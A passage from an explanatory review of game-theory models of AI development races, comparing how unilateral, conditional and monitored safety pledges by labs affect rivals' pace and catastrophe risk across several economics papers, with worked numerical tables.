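A 0.06% share would maximise the labs' combined payoff if all of them adopted it. A lab that adopts it alone finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. The rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance would have fallen by 14 points, to about 61%, so their response accounts for only 4 of the 18 points.

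In every row of the table, rivals slow down but the restrained lab is still worse off. The theorem about small commitments does not help the lab, because these commitments are large and rivals respond weakly. Cutting research from 50% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 points and the lab's payoff by only about 2%, while cutting it to 0.06% lowers the payoff by a fifth. The table covers three chosen levels of restraint. Gan does not calculate which commitment would be best for the lab, so the table doesn't predict what a self-interested lab would pledge.

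A first mover would also be tempted to break any of these promises. With its rivals at 35%, the lab pledged to 0.06% could raise its payoff from 0.38 to about 0.56 by returning to 50% research. The temptation is just as strong if all three labs have promised. Under a shared pledge of 0.06%, each gets about 1.6. A lab that secretly returned to 50% would be almost certain to win the prize and get about 2.2, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 40%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would still gain by going faster after everybody had signed.

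These probabilities are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes it as the top of a range. The paper also fits the model to 25%. In that case, a common rule reduces the danger to 3.8%, and a racing lab's hurdle is 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10% for comparable risks, but they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ can make labs choose 50% research, because discounting and the shared hazard already push them past that share.

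The number of labs matters just as much. With everything else at the baseline, two labs each choose a research share of 11%, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four labs, each chooses 95%, the most that the fixed safety share allows, and the chance rises to 81%. Gan assumes here that each lab keeps its own compute and that adding labs does not itself add hazard. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, labs can slow down as others enter, but total hazard still rises in every case the paper calculates.

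### Pledging safety work instead of a slower pace

A lab could do more safety research without promising to slow down. In Gan's model, when the safety share of all three labs rises together from 5% to 25%, racing labs put 75% of their compute into capability research, up from 50%, because a safer period makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also fixed the pace. Labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets up safety audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed.

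A commitment to openness would end the contest if every lab published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry's frontier. Each lab would then weigh the full hazard of its work, and the labs would choose the same total pace as under a common rule. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, releases come late, labs keep some research to themselves, and foreign competitors can read what domestic ones publish. The result also requires every lab to publish, so a single first mover could not bring it about.

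Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who model firms that can add safety only by giving up speed, are more optimistic about one developer's pledge. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. A plausible reason this differs from Gan's result is that when the danger comes mainly from whoever wins the race, the others have less to fear from losing to a careful rival, like the follower in Currie's model.

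Such a pledge must be credible, and it helps only in some cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar benefit from a cautious public developer, whose entry can lead private firms to behave more carefully. A government project known to put safety before speed is in effect a first mover that does not need to win, so its caution is easier to believe than a company's.

### When caution is a public good

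In these contests, a rival's caution never reduces the value of one's own, but this assumption about how dangers combine may not hold. Suppose developers all contribute to a common stock of precautions, such as safety research that everyone can use, and each addition is worth less than the one before. A rival's caution then reduces the value of one's own. Caution in this case is a public good, meaning it benefits people whether or not they contributed to it.

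Varian's *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods* (1994) shows that people contribute less in total when one moves first than when they all choose at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer values a total stock of caution G at 3 ln G, a less worried rival values it at 2 ln G, and each unit costs its supplier 1. On its own, the more worried developer would want a stock of 3 and the rival a stock of 2.

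If they choose simultaneously, the worried developer supplies all 3 units of caution and the rival none. If the worried developer commits first and pledges nothing, the rival supplies 2 units. Pledging 1 or 2 units leaves the total at 2, because the rival supplies one unit less for each unit pledged. Pledging 3 would raise the total to 3, but the worried developer would supply all of it and its payoff would be 0.3, compared with 2.1 if it pledges nothing. It therefore pledges nothing, and total caution is a third lower than when they choose simultaneously.

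If the less worried developer moves first, it also contributes nothing, but the worried one then supplies all 3 units. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1989), an earlier draft, finds more generally that total contributions are the same as with simultaneous choice if the person who values the good least goes first, and may be smaller if the person who values it most does. It also finds that if the two bid for the right to go first, the one who values the good less wins. In the example, going first is worth 2.8 to the less worried developer and 1.8 to the other.

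In this model, the order of moves helps careless developers, and a safety-minded developer that insists on going first does harm. People usually hope for the opposite from a safety pledge. Two things count against applying this result directly to AI developers. First, a commitment to do little is hard to believe, because a developer can always add precautions later. Once the rival has supplied 2 units, the safety-minded developer would want to add a third, and a rival that expects this supplies nothing. Second, people dislike being exploited. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a laboratory test in which totals were lower when contributions came in sequence, as predicted, but late contributors sometimes punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest.

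Varian also proposes a remedy in which each side first chooses a rate at which it will subsidise the other's contributions. In the only equilibrium, they provide the efficient amount and share the cost in proportion to what each gains from the last unit. In the example, the stock is 5, with the worried developer paying 3 and the rival 2. A plain promise to be careful would have produced no more than the worried developer's own 3 units.

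Climate policy has the same structure. Carbon emitted in one country harms the others, and if each extra tonne does more damage than the last, one country's cut makes each tonne another country emits less harmful. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) examines a country that cuts its emissions partly out of concern for others, and finds that total emissions either fall by less than that country's own cut or rise.

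For AI developers, the practical question is how their individual dangers combine. In the two-country payoffs from Abraham and colleagues, one country's caution gave the other more reason to be cautious when a single racer created all the danger, and less reason when a second racer added more danger than the first. Gan's model multiplies survival chances, which falls between these cases, so the rival's response depends on the contest for the prize.

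### First movers in a supply chain

In some recent models, the first mover is a supplier instead of a rival. A company builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it, and other companies then adapt it for uses such as medicine and travel booking. This is already a Stackelberg model, because the builder naturally moves first.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses one such chain, in which a "generalist" builds the model and a "specialist" adapts it. They share the revenue, which grows with the final product's safety, and each pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of final safety, split equally, and each side's cost equals the square of what it adds. If nothing constrains them, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each earns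 3 after costs.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, which is below what the market already provided. The generalist knows the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless, so it adds nothing, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

| Minimum safety required | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
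|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 from the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 from the generalist, 2.4 from the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The revenue split is fixed in these numbers, whereas Laufer and colleagues also let the two sides bargain over it. The backfiring effect is the same free-riding as in the public-good model, since the first mover cuts its own effort once it is sure that someone else will make up the difference. Requirements on both sides avoid this, as the last row shows. They act as a commitment that neither side could make alone, and both earn more than they did without regulation because each gets the extra safety it had wanted from the other.

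*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a similar chain with several competing companies at the end of it, and does not find that weak rules backfire. In the model, the supplier may invest too little in safety because it isn't paid for all the benefit its work brings to its customers. But competition among the customers generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. This is the reverse of what happens in a race, and it depends on the kind of harm. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, where the company that makes the error pays for it. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so most of its cost would fall outside the company responsible.

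### Waiting for somebody else to find out

Rivals may also respond to a first mover by watching what happens to its product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or later, without knowing for certain whether it is safe. A firm that releases now learns whether its product is dangerous and can withdraw it if so. A firm that waits can run tests, but their results are imperfect. Because the firms use similar technology, each can learn about its own product from the other's experience. The firm that releases first wins a larger market share.

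Two opposite mistakes can follow. One is to release too early. If tests are good, the firms learn nothing from an early release and would earn more together if both waited. Each may still rush to release first to win a larger market share. This becomes more likely as the technologies become more alike, because being first is valuable only if the rival's product is also safe and would otherwise compete, and similar technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together.

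If tests are poor, each firm may prefer to wait and let the other run the risk, so too few release early even when both would gain from doing so. One firm's release gives its rival a reason to wait, because the rival can learn from it. Caution is therefore a strategic substitute here, meaning that when one firm holds back, the other has less reason to wait. But this caution is about release, and may not help anyone learn whether the product is safe.

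When a firm would learn more from tests than from its rival's release, the relationship reverses, and the rival's release makes the firm more eager to release. Choi and colleagues call this "fear of missing out". Sometimes it produces more than one equilibrium, and the firms may rush only because each expects the other to. A visible promise to wait could then remove that expectation, as it does in a stag hunt. The promise would not be enough where rushing is the only equilibrium, because the rival would still want the larger market share. Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable for more of the harm they cause and reducing the advantage of being first, but they note that governments have few ways to reduce that advantage and may have to restrict early releases directly.

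In Choi and colleagues' model, each firm has two chances to act, and in Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep it for the whole period. Rivals in these models cannot watch a pledge being kept for some months and then decide whether to keep matching it. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can do this because they choose their speed continuously.

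## Races in continuous time: stopping first, being seen, being matched

Two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms respond to each other during the race. In one, a firm can only stop for good, so stopping is itself a commitment. In the other, a firm can slow down, pause and speed up whenever it likes, so it holds back only as long as doing so is in its interest.

### Stopping for good

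The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would rather slow down if their competitors did too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask why that is hard to arrange. In their model, two equally strong firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. It keeps earning from its existing technology, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead. A disaster may end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster strikes, the hazard, depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

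A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage but exposes them to the hazard, so it should continue while the percentage gain is larger than the hazard. The gain depends on the rival's technology level, so Fudenberg and Koh use two benchmarks. The frozen-rival point is the technology level at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would advance no further. The monopolist's point is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

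In one of their examples, a logit contest like Gan's divides the market between the firms. A year's lead gives a firm 73% of the market, and its own progress makes the market worth 30% more to it each year (all rates compound continuously). If the firms are level, carrying on raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 a year: 0.3 from the bigger market and 0.5 from a bigger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40% a year, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years, which is the frozen-rival point. A monopolist would stop after 1.9 years, because it already has most of the market and gains less from a longer lead.

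When firms see each other's stops immediately, no equilibrium takes the race past the frozen-rival point. The proof works backwards from the case where one firm has already stopped. When the other firm reaches the frozen-rival point, its gain from carrying on is no larger than the hazard, so it stops too. If both firms are still running at that point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop as well. If it carries on, the best it can hope for is that the rival stays put, and even then the gain from going further is no larger than the hazard, so it stops. The argument also works for more than two firms, because all those still running see each stop, down to the last one.

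The race always gets at least as far as the point where a monopolist would stop. Whichever firm stops last has a rival that is level with it or behind. In the model, a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress less valuable, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms won't stop together before that point, because either could gain by continuing a little longer.

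The cap can still be very high. In the example, the chance of disaster within 3.5 years is 78%. If the two firms could sign a binding agreement, both would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. The table compares these outcomes with one firm stopping alone after a year. The figures are not in the paper but follow from its formulas. Payoffs are in multiples of the whole market's initial yearly value.

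| Outcome | Years until the last firm stops | Chance of disaster | First mover's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bind themselves to stop after one year | 1.0 | 22% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| One firm stops alone after one year | 2.3 | 54% | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Both run to the frozen-rival point | 3.5 | 78% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If one firm stops early, its rival also stops sooner than it otherwise would, because it gains less from going further once it is well ahead. The chance of disaster falls by 24 percentage points, but the first mover's payoff falls by almost half, so in this example neither firm volunteers to stop first and both continue to the frozen-rival point. Only at that point does the rival respond to a stop by stopping immediately, because the danger is then so great that it would want to stop even with no one left to race.

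If market share depends more heavily on a lead, the two firms may stop at different times. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the contest is about 1.8 times as steep as in the example, one firm stops early and the other keeps racing for a while, but stops before the frozen-rival point. The first firm to stop could race longer, but its rival would then race longer too.

### When the news comes late

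Suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a monitoring lag of uncertain length. The news is always true, but until it arrives the firm cannot be sure whether its rival is still running or has already stopped. Meanwhile the firm that has stopped loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for firms whose profits grow by 50% a year from their own progress and shrink by 25% a year from their rival's. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. The hazard rate is constant at 1 a year, so a race that nobody stops lasts one year on average before disaster. Continuing isn't worth the risk even at the start, and if news were instant, both firms would stop immediately. Stopping then would be worth 10 times a firm's yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times if neither ever stopped.

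The next table gives, in the same units, the value of stopping first when the rival continues until it learns of the stop. It also gives the value of continuing after the rival has stopped, and stopping only when news of the rival's stop arrives.

| Average lag | Stopping first | Carrying on until the news comes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |

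With a lag of 15 years, stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever. With any longer lag, a firm that expects its rival to race until hearing of a stop does better to race as well, so endless racing is an equilibrium. It is the worst of several, since there are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

Fifteen years is a very long lag for a race that lasts one year on average. The paper's formula still gives long limits with other values. The limit is five years at a hazard of 0.5 a year, the lowest at which these firms would want to stop at all, and three years if the hazard is 1 and firms discount at 50% a year. For payoffs like these, slow news alone is a weak explanation of a race that never ends.

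It explains much better why a race goes on too long. In every row of the table, a firm does better by continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped than by stopping first. Each firm wants both to stop but wants the other to stop first, which economists call a war of attrition. With a lag of one month, stopping second instead of first is worth about half a year's profit, but each month that both keep racing costs a firm slightly more than that. Holding out much longer than the lag is therefore unprofitable. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, and the expected overshoot past the frozen-rival point is of the same order as the average lag. Shortening the lag reduces the overshoot roughly in proportion.

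### Doubting the rival

So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Now suppose each thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a developer that considers the danger negligible would behave the same way.

With the same payoffs and an average lag of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. If this probability is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because one firm's stop is too unlikely to lead the other to stop. Between 9% and 17%, there are two kinds of equilibrium, one in which rational firms all stop at the start and one in which they all race forever. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a rational firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop gains by stopping first. Two rational firms may still fail to stop,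 but the chance of this is bounded. It is at most 4% if each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational.

These thresholds are low because a firm that will probably lose everything within a year or two if the race continues risks little by stopping first, even if its rival is unlikely to be rational. If the hazard were 0.5 a year, a firm would stop first only if it believed there was at least a 19% chance that its rival was rational, however quickly the rival could see that it had stopped.

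Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

| Average lag | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Longer than 28 months | Both stopping together and endless racing are possible |
| Between 7 and 28 months | Only endless racing |
| Shorter than 7 months | Stopping first pays, so endless racing is no longer certain |

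The reason is that the firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on the same date without waiting for proof, but then each is tempted to keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. Faster news makes this free-riding more attractive, and once the lag is down to 28 months the arrangement fails. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and count on the other to follow. Faster news helps here because a rational rival follows sooner, but at this level of trust the lag has to fall below seven months before the gamble is worthwhile. Even instant news would leave up to a 30% chance that two rational firms race forever.

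A first mover relies on its rival seeing it stop and then stopping too, so better monitoring helps it. But if two firms have quietly been relying on stopping together, a modest improvement in monitoring could end their restraint.

### Signals that may be wrong

In theory, late news of the first mover's choice is less of a problem than false news. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that the advantage of committing first can disappear if there is even a slight chance that the second mover misperceives the first mover's choice. The game below comes from an experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. Earnings are in German marks, with the first mover's listed first.

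| | Second mover yields | Second mover stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| First mover commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| First mover does not commit | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the second mover can see the choice, it yields to a commitment and otherwise stands firm, so the first mover commits and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20. Suppose instead that the second mover receives a report that is wrong 1% of the time, and that everybody expects the first mover to commit. The second mover then treats any report of no commitment as an error and yields anyway. The first mover can therefore earn 6.40 by quietly skipping the commitment, so the expectation cannot hold. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium left is the one they would have reached by moving at the same time.

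Bagwell's objection applies only to promises that the first mover would gain by breaking unseen. In a stag hunt, a first mover gains nothing by cheating on a rival that matches its caution, so a little noise in what the rival observes does no harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader that pledges full safety would gain by cheating, so the objection applies to its pledge.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. His game always has one of these that is close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example with 1% errors, the first mover commits 99% of the time. The second mover always yields to a report of commitment, and yields about half the time to a report of no commitment, which is equally likely to be mistaken or true. This partial resistance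 is enough to keep the first mover willing to commit. The first mover earns 4.78, almost the full 4.80.

Huck and Müller tested which prediction better matched how people behave. Their 120 students played five rounds, each against a new opponent, with reports that were always right, wrong 1% of the time or wrong 10% of the time. With 1% errors, 13 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in an extra session of ten rounds, 9 out of 11 committed by the end. Committing was worthwhile because second movers mostly trusted the report. Unreliable reports might do more damage in a race that is run only once, since beginners facing the noisier reports did start out much as Bagwell predicted.

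Later theory supports both sides. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all such games, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation survives a small amount of noise, though a particular one may not. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of observing the first move can destroy the value of commitment just as noise can, but that the value returns if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the whole value of moving first in a contest where the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal.

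### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few developers would promise never to build anything better, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause can be temporary. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, advances at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is past the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is past it, the hazard rises or stays the same as the distance grows. A pause at that point ends the danger only when the threshold catches up.

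A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. When the firms are tied, pacing means both advance along the threshold at speed g. The paper summarizes the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold its actual value.

Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but nobody runs any risk. Pacing together is therefore better than racing together when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress still reduces its profits. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the effective hazard is greater than (1 − g)α.

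These cutoffs divide races into three kinds. The paper first considers strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold stand, and not on how they got there. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½:

| Effective hazard | In general | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

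The middle band resembles a stag hunt, but in the pacing equilibrium the laggard races at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and only then matches the leader's slowdown. It has no reason to slow earlier. Only the more advanced firm creates danger, so catching up adds none, and a slower laggard would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

The published example sets the discount rate r at 3 and the effective hazard at 0.9, inside the middle band. Only the proportions between the rates matter, so the unit of time can be any length. If it is 30 years, firms discount at 10% a year, racing raises a firm's own profits by about 7% a year, and the effective hazard is 3% a year.

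The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, or six years. Each payoff below is relative to that firm's initial profit rate. The paper gives the leader's first two payoffs, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Leader | After the laggard catches up | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
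|---|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | It never does, and both race | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Slows down at first | Both race | 0.3396 | 0.4282 |
| Slows down at first | Both pace | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |

If the rival always races, the slowdown brings a few safe years but loses the lead, and the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety and makes the leader about 7% better off. The leader cannot tell from the rival's behaviour which kind it faces while the rival is catching up, because both kinds race during that time.

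The laggard gains much more than the leader, 36% if pacing follows and 24% even if it doesn't. Each would rather have the other wait, as in the one-shot race.

A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With these numbers, slowing down at once is better than racing forever only if the lead is less than about 0.29, because a bigger lead takes longer to give up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader could use a big lead to be safer. In this model, the leader can't give up part of its lead and keep the rest, because the laggard doesn't stop until the two are level.

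The leader's choice also depends on how far past the threshold it starts. If it is somewhat past, it may continue a little further and then pause, letting both the laggard and safety research catch up. If it is too far past, it races forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while exposed to too much danger.

Faster safety research favours pacing in this model, because the firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever anyone is past the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8 and takes the race out of the middle band. In Gan's model, labs instead respond to better safety research by racing harder. The results differ because safety in Gan's model reduces the danger at any speed, while in this model it sets a speed at which there is no danger, and the firms lose that protection as soon as they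 go faster. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium in some races even when g is very close to 1.

### The grim trigger and the hidden model

The firms can also threaten each other with a grim trigger, under which both pace until either speeds up, and then both race forever. The paper proves that, starting from a tie at the threshold, the trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers pacing forever to racing forever. The proof assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. This makes the threat believable, because a firm's best response to a racing rival is then to race. Schelling would call such a threat a warning, because the firm would want to carry it out.

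With the profits used here, the grim trigger works in exactly the same races as the pacing equilibrium that needs no threats. But it is harsher, because one lapse ends cooperation for good. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that jumps ahead may later wait for its rival, and then both pace again.

Threats matter more when rivals can't see what a firm has built. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so the paper adds a fixed deployment lag. A model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag. A firm that breaks the arrangement keeps the lead it built while its rival couldn't see, even after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

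The longest lag that sustains pacing is the one at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. The formula requires a hazard with an upper limit below (1 − g)α. If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as anyone passes the threshold, and the other numbers from the example stay the same, cheating is worth 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L) for a lag of L, and pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal at L = 0.61, which is 18 years if a unit of time is 30 years.

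The tolerable lag is much shorter in a faster and more competitive industry. Suppose that a year of racing against a rival that stands still multiplies a firm's profits by seven, while a year of racing by the rival alone cuts them by 85%. Suppose also that firms discount at 30% a year, the hazard past the threshold is 0.3 a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Pacing permanently is then worth twice as much as racing, but a firm still gains by cheating if the lag exceeds about 10 months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a lag of months can matter when a small lead is worth a lot.

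If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag, because each prefers to pace even against a rival that races. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Between these levels, firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside body such as the evaluation organisation METR monitor it from inside the company. A developer can make this commitment without promising to slow down, and it makes any later promise to slow down easier to believe.

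### A laggard that gambles

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced technology is dangerous, so a laggard can hurry without adding any risk. Stafford and colleagues drop this assumption in a model where two states learn step by step, and partly by luck, how to use a new technology such as an AI weapon. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the technology may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both sides, or achieve nothing. A state that waits long enough masters the technology fully, which removes the danger.

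A laggard that is certain to lose if it waits may be tempted to use its technology now, even at the risk of disaster. Let disaster be worth −1, victory 0 and defeat −e, where e is the laggard's enmity. Suppose that using the technology now gives a 30% chance of victory, a 20% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of no effect, in which case the laggard loses. Waiting is worth −e and the gamble is worth −0.2 − 0.5e, so the laggard gambles if e is above 0.4. In general, it gambles when its enmity multiplied by the combined chance of victory and disaster is greater than the chance of disaster.

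A close, hostile laggard therefore takes the risk, because it doesn't know how to use the technology safely and expects to lose if it waits until it does. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can then hope to win by using an equally powerful version with much less risk. A hostile laggard can also make the leader reckless, since winning quickly is one way for the leader to prevent a disaster that the laggard might cause.

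For a leader considering a pause, the effect of letting the laggard catch up depends on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, both start to use the technology once the laggard has caught up, so a narrow gap is more dangerous than a wide one. If they are very hostile and the laggard is already capable, letting it catch up makes both safer. A hostile laggard that is too far behind to gamble on the technology is also safe for now, but a long pause by the leader could bring it close enough to do so. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap and would prefer that rivals reduce their enmity, which in their model never increases the danger and often reduces it.

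A careful leader may also want to share its safety research, but this can backfire. In one example with e = 0.3, states do not use their most powerful version at any stage of the race if each use carries more than a 20% chance of disaster, but use it at every stage if the chance is below 17%. Research that cut the risk of each use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. At higher levels of enmity, states are more willing to use the technology anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

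## Conditional promises: "we hold back if you do"

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* respond to each other as the race goes on. A developer can also publish its responses in advance by making a conditional commitment, a rule that sets its own safety level for every level its rivals might choose. An unconditional commitment is the special case in which the developer's level is the same whatever its rivals choose.

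### A rule for the leader

In Armstrong and colleagues' race with e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 if nobody commits. If the leader pledges full safety unconditionally, the laggard overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.9. Now suppose the leader publishes a rule. It will be fully safe as long as the laggard's safety is at least 0.9, and otherwise it will be exactly 0.1 safer than the laggard. (Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such rules, but the figures follow from their payoffs.)

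The leader wins ties, so the laggard can no longer win. If the laggard lowers its safety level to 0.6, the leader drops to 0.7 and still wins, and the laggard gets half of 0.7, or 0.35. If the laggard drops to 0, the leader drops to 0.1 and the laggard gets 0.05. The laggard does best at 0.9 or above, where the leader stays fully safe. The leader then gets 1 and the laggard gets 0.5.

The payoffs are the same as when the laggard commits first, because the rule makes the leader choose after the laggard. The laggard would have preferred an unconditional pledge from the leader, which was worth 0.9 to it.

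The rule is also easy to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as credible if adversaries believe that whoever made it will keep it. In game theory, they believe this when keeping it is the rational choice at the time. Suppose the laggard has cut its safety to 0.6. If the leader moves to 0.7, it wins and gets 0.7. With any more safety it loses and gets 0.3, and with any less it wins but runs a needless risk. The rule therefore commits the leader to its own best response, and Schelling would call such a commitment a warning. A threat to drop all safety would frighten the laggard more, but carrying it out would leave the leader with 0 instead of 0.7, so a laggard that understands the leader's payoffs can ignore it.

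*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), a formal treatment of conditional commitments, mentions a similar promise by retailers to match any competitor's price. The promise removes competitors' reason to cut prices, even though it sounds fiercely competitive. When every seller makes it, each does best by charging the monopoly price.

### If the leader sees the cut too late

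The rule works only if the leader notices a cut and can respond before the race ends. Suppose this happens with probability q. A laggard that cuts its safety to just under 0.9 gets 0.9 if the leader doesn't respond in time. If the leader does respond, it lowers its own safety slightly, and the laggard still gets almost the 0.5 it would have had by holding back. The laggard loses almost nothing if it is caught, so it makes the cut unless q is exactly 1.

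To deter the rival from cutting safety, the leader must threaten to lower its own safety further than its best response would. If it detects 90% of cuts, it must threaten a safety level of 0.91, when its best response would be nearly 1. If it detects half of them, it must threaten 0.2, and below 44% even dropping all safety would not be enough. A leader that detects fewer cuts therefore needs a harsher threat, which it would be less willing to carry out.

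Missing a few safety cuts does the leader limited damage in this example. With q = 0.9 and the mild rule, the leader's average payoff is about 0.95, because the laggard only needs to lower its safety to just under 0.9. A leader that never sees cuts gets 0.45, the same as from an unconditional pledge.

### Crossed conditions

When both sides publish rules, the outcome has to satisfy both, and more than one outcome may do so. Two developers who each promise to hold back if the other does can keep their promises by both holding back or by both racing. Kalai and colleagues point this out for the prisoner's dilemma. They add that no outcome fits if one player promises to match the other's choice and the other promises to do the opposite. Similarly, no pair of prices fits if two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50.

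The same thing can happen in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Here the leader keeps to the rule above, and the laggard publishes one of three rules:

| Laggard's rule | Safety levels that satisfy both rules (leader, laggard) |
|---|---|
| Always 0.1 below the leader | Any pair from 1 and 0.9 down to 0.1 and 0 |
| Always just low enough to overtake the leader | Only 0.1 and 0 |
| Always the same as the leader | Only 1 and 1 |

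Under the first rule, each side only keeps its distance from the other, and nothing determines how careful they both are. Under the second, they push each other to a 90% chance of disaster, compared with 80% without any promises. Under the third, they reach full safety because the laggard goes a little further than it has to and the leader responds in kind. The laggard loses nothing by doing this, since the leader's rule already makes it impossible for the laggard to win.

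The two sides can therefore get out of the trap if one takes a step that the other's promise doesn't strictly require. The leader's early slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is one such step.

Another option is for a commitment to take effect for everyone at once. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states to change how they choose the president, takes effect in all member states together once enough have joined, so no state has to go first. A developer could likewise sign a pledge that begins only when its rivals have signed. This solves the problem of going first, but each developer could still be tempted to keep racing until the others find out.

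### Promises about promises

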